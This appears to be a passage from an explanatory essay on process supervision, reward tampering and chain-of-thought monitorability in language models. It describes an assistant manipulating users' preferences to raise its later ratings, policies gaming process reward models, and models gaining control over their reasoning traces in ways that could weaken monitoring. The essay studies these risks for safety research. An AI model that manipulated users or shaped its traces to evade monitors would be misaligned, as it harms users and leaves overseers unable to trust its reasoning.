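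A mistake may also become visible long after the agent makes it. For example, an agent might copy the wrong total from a spreadsheet at step 4 and email it to a client at step 20. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had ten graduate students in AI mark where the mistake was made and where it became visible in failed runs, along with the type of error and the steps that supported their judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed 89% to 99% of the time on whether a run had succeeded, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. These figures do not measure agreement on which step caused the failure, which is harder to judge. A developer training a PRM needs to know that step, because penalising only the email would teach the agent to avoid sending messages rather than to check the total.

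## Does rewarding approved steps make a model's reasoning more trustworthy?

Researchers proposed process supervision for safety before anyone had shown that it improved accuracy. They expected a model trained on people's approval of its steps to reason in ways people could follow and to have less incentive to game its results. Experiments support some of this for the text a model writes, but there is much less evidence about the computation that produces it.

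### Reasoning that people endorse

Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards the reasoning itself instead of using the result as a proxy for good behaviour. They also expect it to make reasoning easier to interpret, since it encourages the model to follow a process people have endorsed. Uesato and colleagues similarly argue that outcome supervision may lead a model to a strategy nobody understands if that is the easiest way to a highly rated result. Under process supervision, annotators are less likely to approve a step they can't understand.

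The drawback is that whoever judges the steps has to understand the task. In computer chip design, an example from Uesato and colleagues, a program can optimise a layout using measurements such as power consumption and area, but a person needs detailed expert knowledge to judge each design decision. The researchers think process supervision can stay competitive in general only if human understanding improves, through training, work with experts, or AI tools that help people evaluate difficult work.

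Neither founding study tested the safety claim directly. Lightman and colleagues did no RL, so their claim was a prediction. Uesato and colleagues found that ORM-RL produced about as few step errors as PRM-RL from the same starting point, so the low error rate did not depend on human step labels.

Rewarding approved steps does not inherently make a model's reasoning more trustworthy. Ought warned in 2022 that proxy objectives do not fully separate what is good from what merely seems good, and step ratings are such a proxy. Annotators miss errors, and policies trained against a process reward model have received high scores for blank lines.

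### The incentive to tamper

Uesato and colleagues also argue that process supervision weakens the incentive to tamper, which means corrupting the source of feedback to get better feedback. For example, an assistant trained to maximise a user's total satisfaction could steer the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action separately, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favour that action.

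Suppose the assistant handles ten requests from one user. Its first answer can be manipulative, lowering that answer's own rating by 0.1 but making the user easier to please, which raises each of the nine later ratings by 0.1. The manipulative answer scores 0.8 higher than the alternative if training credits it with the sum of all ten ratings, but 0.1 lower if training credits it only with its own.

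The benefit therefore depends on how training uses the ratings. In the formula for returns, the first answer counts by itself only if γ, the weight of later rewards, is 0. DeepMind's PRM-RL met this condition because it treated every step as a separate episode. PURE did not, because an early step's return can depend on a later step's score. This makes little difference in a mathematics problem, which has no user to influence, but it could matter for an agent that deals with people.

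When γ is 0, a step that helps only later gets no reward for that benefit unless the annotator recognises its value at the time. For example, an assistant that asks a customer a dull but necessary question gets credit for it only if the annotator sees why the question was needed.

The source of the ratings also matters. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person can judge a step directly or defer to an evaluation of its results. Monte Carlo labels are also based on results. If the measured result is user satisfaction, a manipulative step that reliably produces it will get a high score. A PRM trained on such labels brings back the incentive that process supervision was supposed to weaken, even though it scores every step.

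A developer could instead keep the outcome measure and penalise tampering whenever it appears. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for tampering that people can detect, and it is hard to tell whether a system has changed what its users want. Many small decisions can each look innocent but have a large effect together. The developer may fix the most visible cases and leave their cause in place.

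The tampering argument is plausible, but school mathematics can't test it. Uesato and colleagues listed it among the motivations that experiments had not yet validated.

### Safety without a loss of accuracy

Developers often expect a safer method to make a model perform worse, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. A large loss discourages adoption because developers are under pressure to release their most capable model. Lightman and colleagues described process supervision as having a "negative alignment tax" because their process reward model chose correct solutions more often than their outcome reward model did. They hoped this would lead more developers to adopt process supervision, but said they didn't know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

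Better selection among finished solutions does not show that a policy trained on approved steps would be both safer and more accurate. Later results are less favourable to human step labels. PRMs trained on automatic labels choose right answers about as well as those trained on human labels, and DeepSeek trained R1 without a PRM. Paying annotators also adds to the alignment tax, while checking final answers requires almost no annotation. Ought had expected strong pressure to optimise systems for overall results, and developers have mostly done this for problems with an answer key.

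### Sound text and the computation behind it

In the pencil problem, a model might write "24" and use that number to work out 19. Or it might compute 19 internally before writing anything and then produce the same three lines as an explanation. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. An annotator would give both traces the same labels, because a step label records only whether the text is sound.

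A researcher can look for the difference by editing the trace, for example by changing 24 to 26 in the first line and having the model continue. If the model now answers 21, it used the written number. If it still answers 19, the answer came at least partly from something other than the written number, although the model may have detected the mistake and corrected it without writing the correction down. Annotators who only read a finished trace can't run this test.

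The maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues show that a model can reach correct answers while writing invalid reasoning. Models trained on traces from the wrong mazes solved most new mazes without writing a valid trace for any of them. Because these models were small and their training data was deliberately mismatched, the result doesn't show how commercial models typically behave.

Uesato and colleagues worry most about the gap between a model's written reasoning and its computation in domains where the model might deceive people. They make an exception for strictly modular systems, which divide the work among separate calls to a model. If each call receives only the text of the previous step, any information passed between steps has to be in that text, though the computation inside each call is still hidden.

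In more recent work, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measure faithfulness indirectly through two properties: how well a model reasons without writing a trace, and how much it can control what its trace contains. A model that can't solve a problem without writing must do some of its reasoning in the text, but one that can may not need the text at all. The researchers found that base models that are better at predicting text also reason better without a trace, as do models with certain changes to their architecture. RL and training on model-generated data can increase control over the trace. They call both properties imperfect proxies, but conclude that traces will become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

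Models have already gained more control over their reasoning traces. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of control as reassuring. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra later followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of tests on medium-length traces, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This weakens the assumption that a model couldn't alter its traces unprompted, though it doesn't show that models do so.

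### What developers say they do

Rewarding a trace can make it less informative to overseers, so some developers now try to separate the text they reward from the text they monitor.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, states that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-backed argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, reviewing training data by hand and with AI agents, and adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment.

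The recommendation would rule out a PRM that scores private reasoning during RL, because that PRM is an automated grader that reads the reasoning. It would still allow a PRM that scores only the written solution, or a grader that judges an agent's actions, which is where the argument about tampering matters most. These are initial guidelines, and publishing them doesn't prove that every training run at OpenAI follows them.

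OpenAI still uses traces for monitoring. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes this in its reasoning. OpenAI says that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that it monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools.

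Some researchers think the better remedy is a different reward. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For a question *q*, a trace *c* and an output *y*, it is the average of

log₂ [*p*(*y* | *q*, *c*) / *p*(*y* | *q*)].

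Suppose an observer who has seen only the pencil problem gives the output "19" a 50% chance, and one who has also read the trace gives it 90%. The trace has then provided log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, of information about the output. If the estimate had stayed at 50%, the trace would have provided 0 bits.

The method needs no human labels and no monitor. It was tested on three models whose traces earlier training had made less useful for monitoring, and all three improved. On models without this problem, the method made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses from the trace. These results suggest that a reward's effect on the trace depends on what it rewards.

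Informative reasoning isn't necessarily sound, though. A trace that begins "Four rows of 6 pencils make 26" and leads to the output "21" is wrong but predicts the output well. A trace can also predict an output without explaining it, for example by stating the answer immediately. A developer would still need step labels or answer checks to tell whether the reasoning is correct.

### Judging only the written solution

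A developer can have annotators label the written solution and can leave the private reasoning out of the reward. This is also the practical choice for outsiders when a developer hides the raw reasoning. DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier scored only what the proof writer submitted, shows that the approach can work in RL.

If a model reasons privately first, its written solution is an outcome of that reasoning. The model can guess the answer and then write a sound derivation, and the annotator will approve it. The claim that process supervision directly rewards good reasoning then applies only to the written solution.

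Whether this is a problem depends on what readers need the solution for. A valid proof is valid however the model found it, and a reader can check every line. But if a model advises a bank to refuse a loan, the bank needs to know whether the reasons in its explanation led to the advice. An approved explanation could leave out a reason that the bank would have rejected. For decisions like this, step labels on the explanation need support from other evidence, such as tests that change one fact about the applicant and check whether the advice changes.

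The separation may also be incomplete, because one network writes both texts and training on the written solution can change the private reasoning too. A developer who relies on the private reasoning for monitoring therefore has to keep measuring how informative it is, even if no grader reads it. Annotators can help by labelling samples of the private reasoning to estimate how often it contains errors, as long as those labels are kept out of the reward.

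### Selecting traces for fine-tuning

SFT seems to avoid the problem because it has no reward model. But choosing which traces to keep can have the same effect as rewarding them. In a simple form of RL, each trace changes the policy by

*R* × ∇ log π(trace),

where *R* is the reward and ∇ log π(trace) is the adjustment that makes the trace more probable. If kept traces have a reward of 1 and discarded ones a reward of 0, the discarded traces drop out, and what remains is the SFT update on the kept ones. The match is exact only if the current policy wrote the traces.

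Even a mild annotator preference adds up over repeated rounds of fine-tuning. Suppose 20% of a policy's traces begin by restating the question, and annotators approve 90% of those but only 60% of the rest. After one round of fine-tuning on approved traces, the share rises to about 27%, assuming the policy reproduces the mix it was trained on. After five rounds, it reaches about 65%, although nobody intended to reward the habit. The same arithmetic applies to any feature that affects approval, whether or not it is related to correctness.

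A filter that reads private reasoning therefore raises the same concern as a grader that reads it during RL. OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL, so a developer could follow them and still select fine-tuning traces by what the private reasoning contains. Filtering by the final answer or the written solution puts less direct pressure on the reasoning. The ReasonFlux-PRM results suggest that this doesn't have to make the data worse, since one large PRM chose slightly better traces when given only the written solutions.

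The policy still learns to imitate the private reasoning in every trace the developer keeps. The developer could exclude that reasoning from the loss, but would probably lose much of the benefit. When Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning from their training traces and kept the written solutions, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original. Even unfiltered traces may not be neutral, given what Pachocki reports about model-generated data.

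Repaired and rewritten traces need the most caution. DeepSeek's annotators rewrote R1-Zero traces, and *Weasel* added reasoning to an expert's actions. In both cases, the resulting text is not what led to the answer or action. It can still teach a policy useful methods, but a developer who uses many such traces should test whether the policy's answers depend on its written reasoning before treating that reasoning as an explanation.
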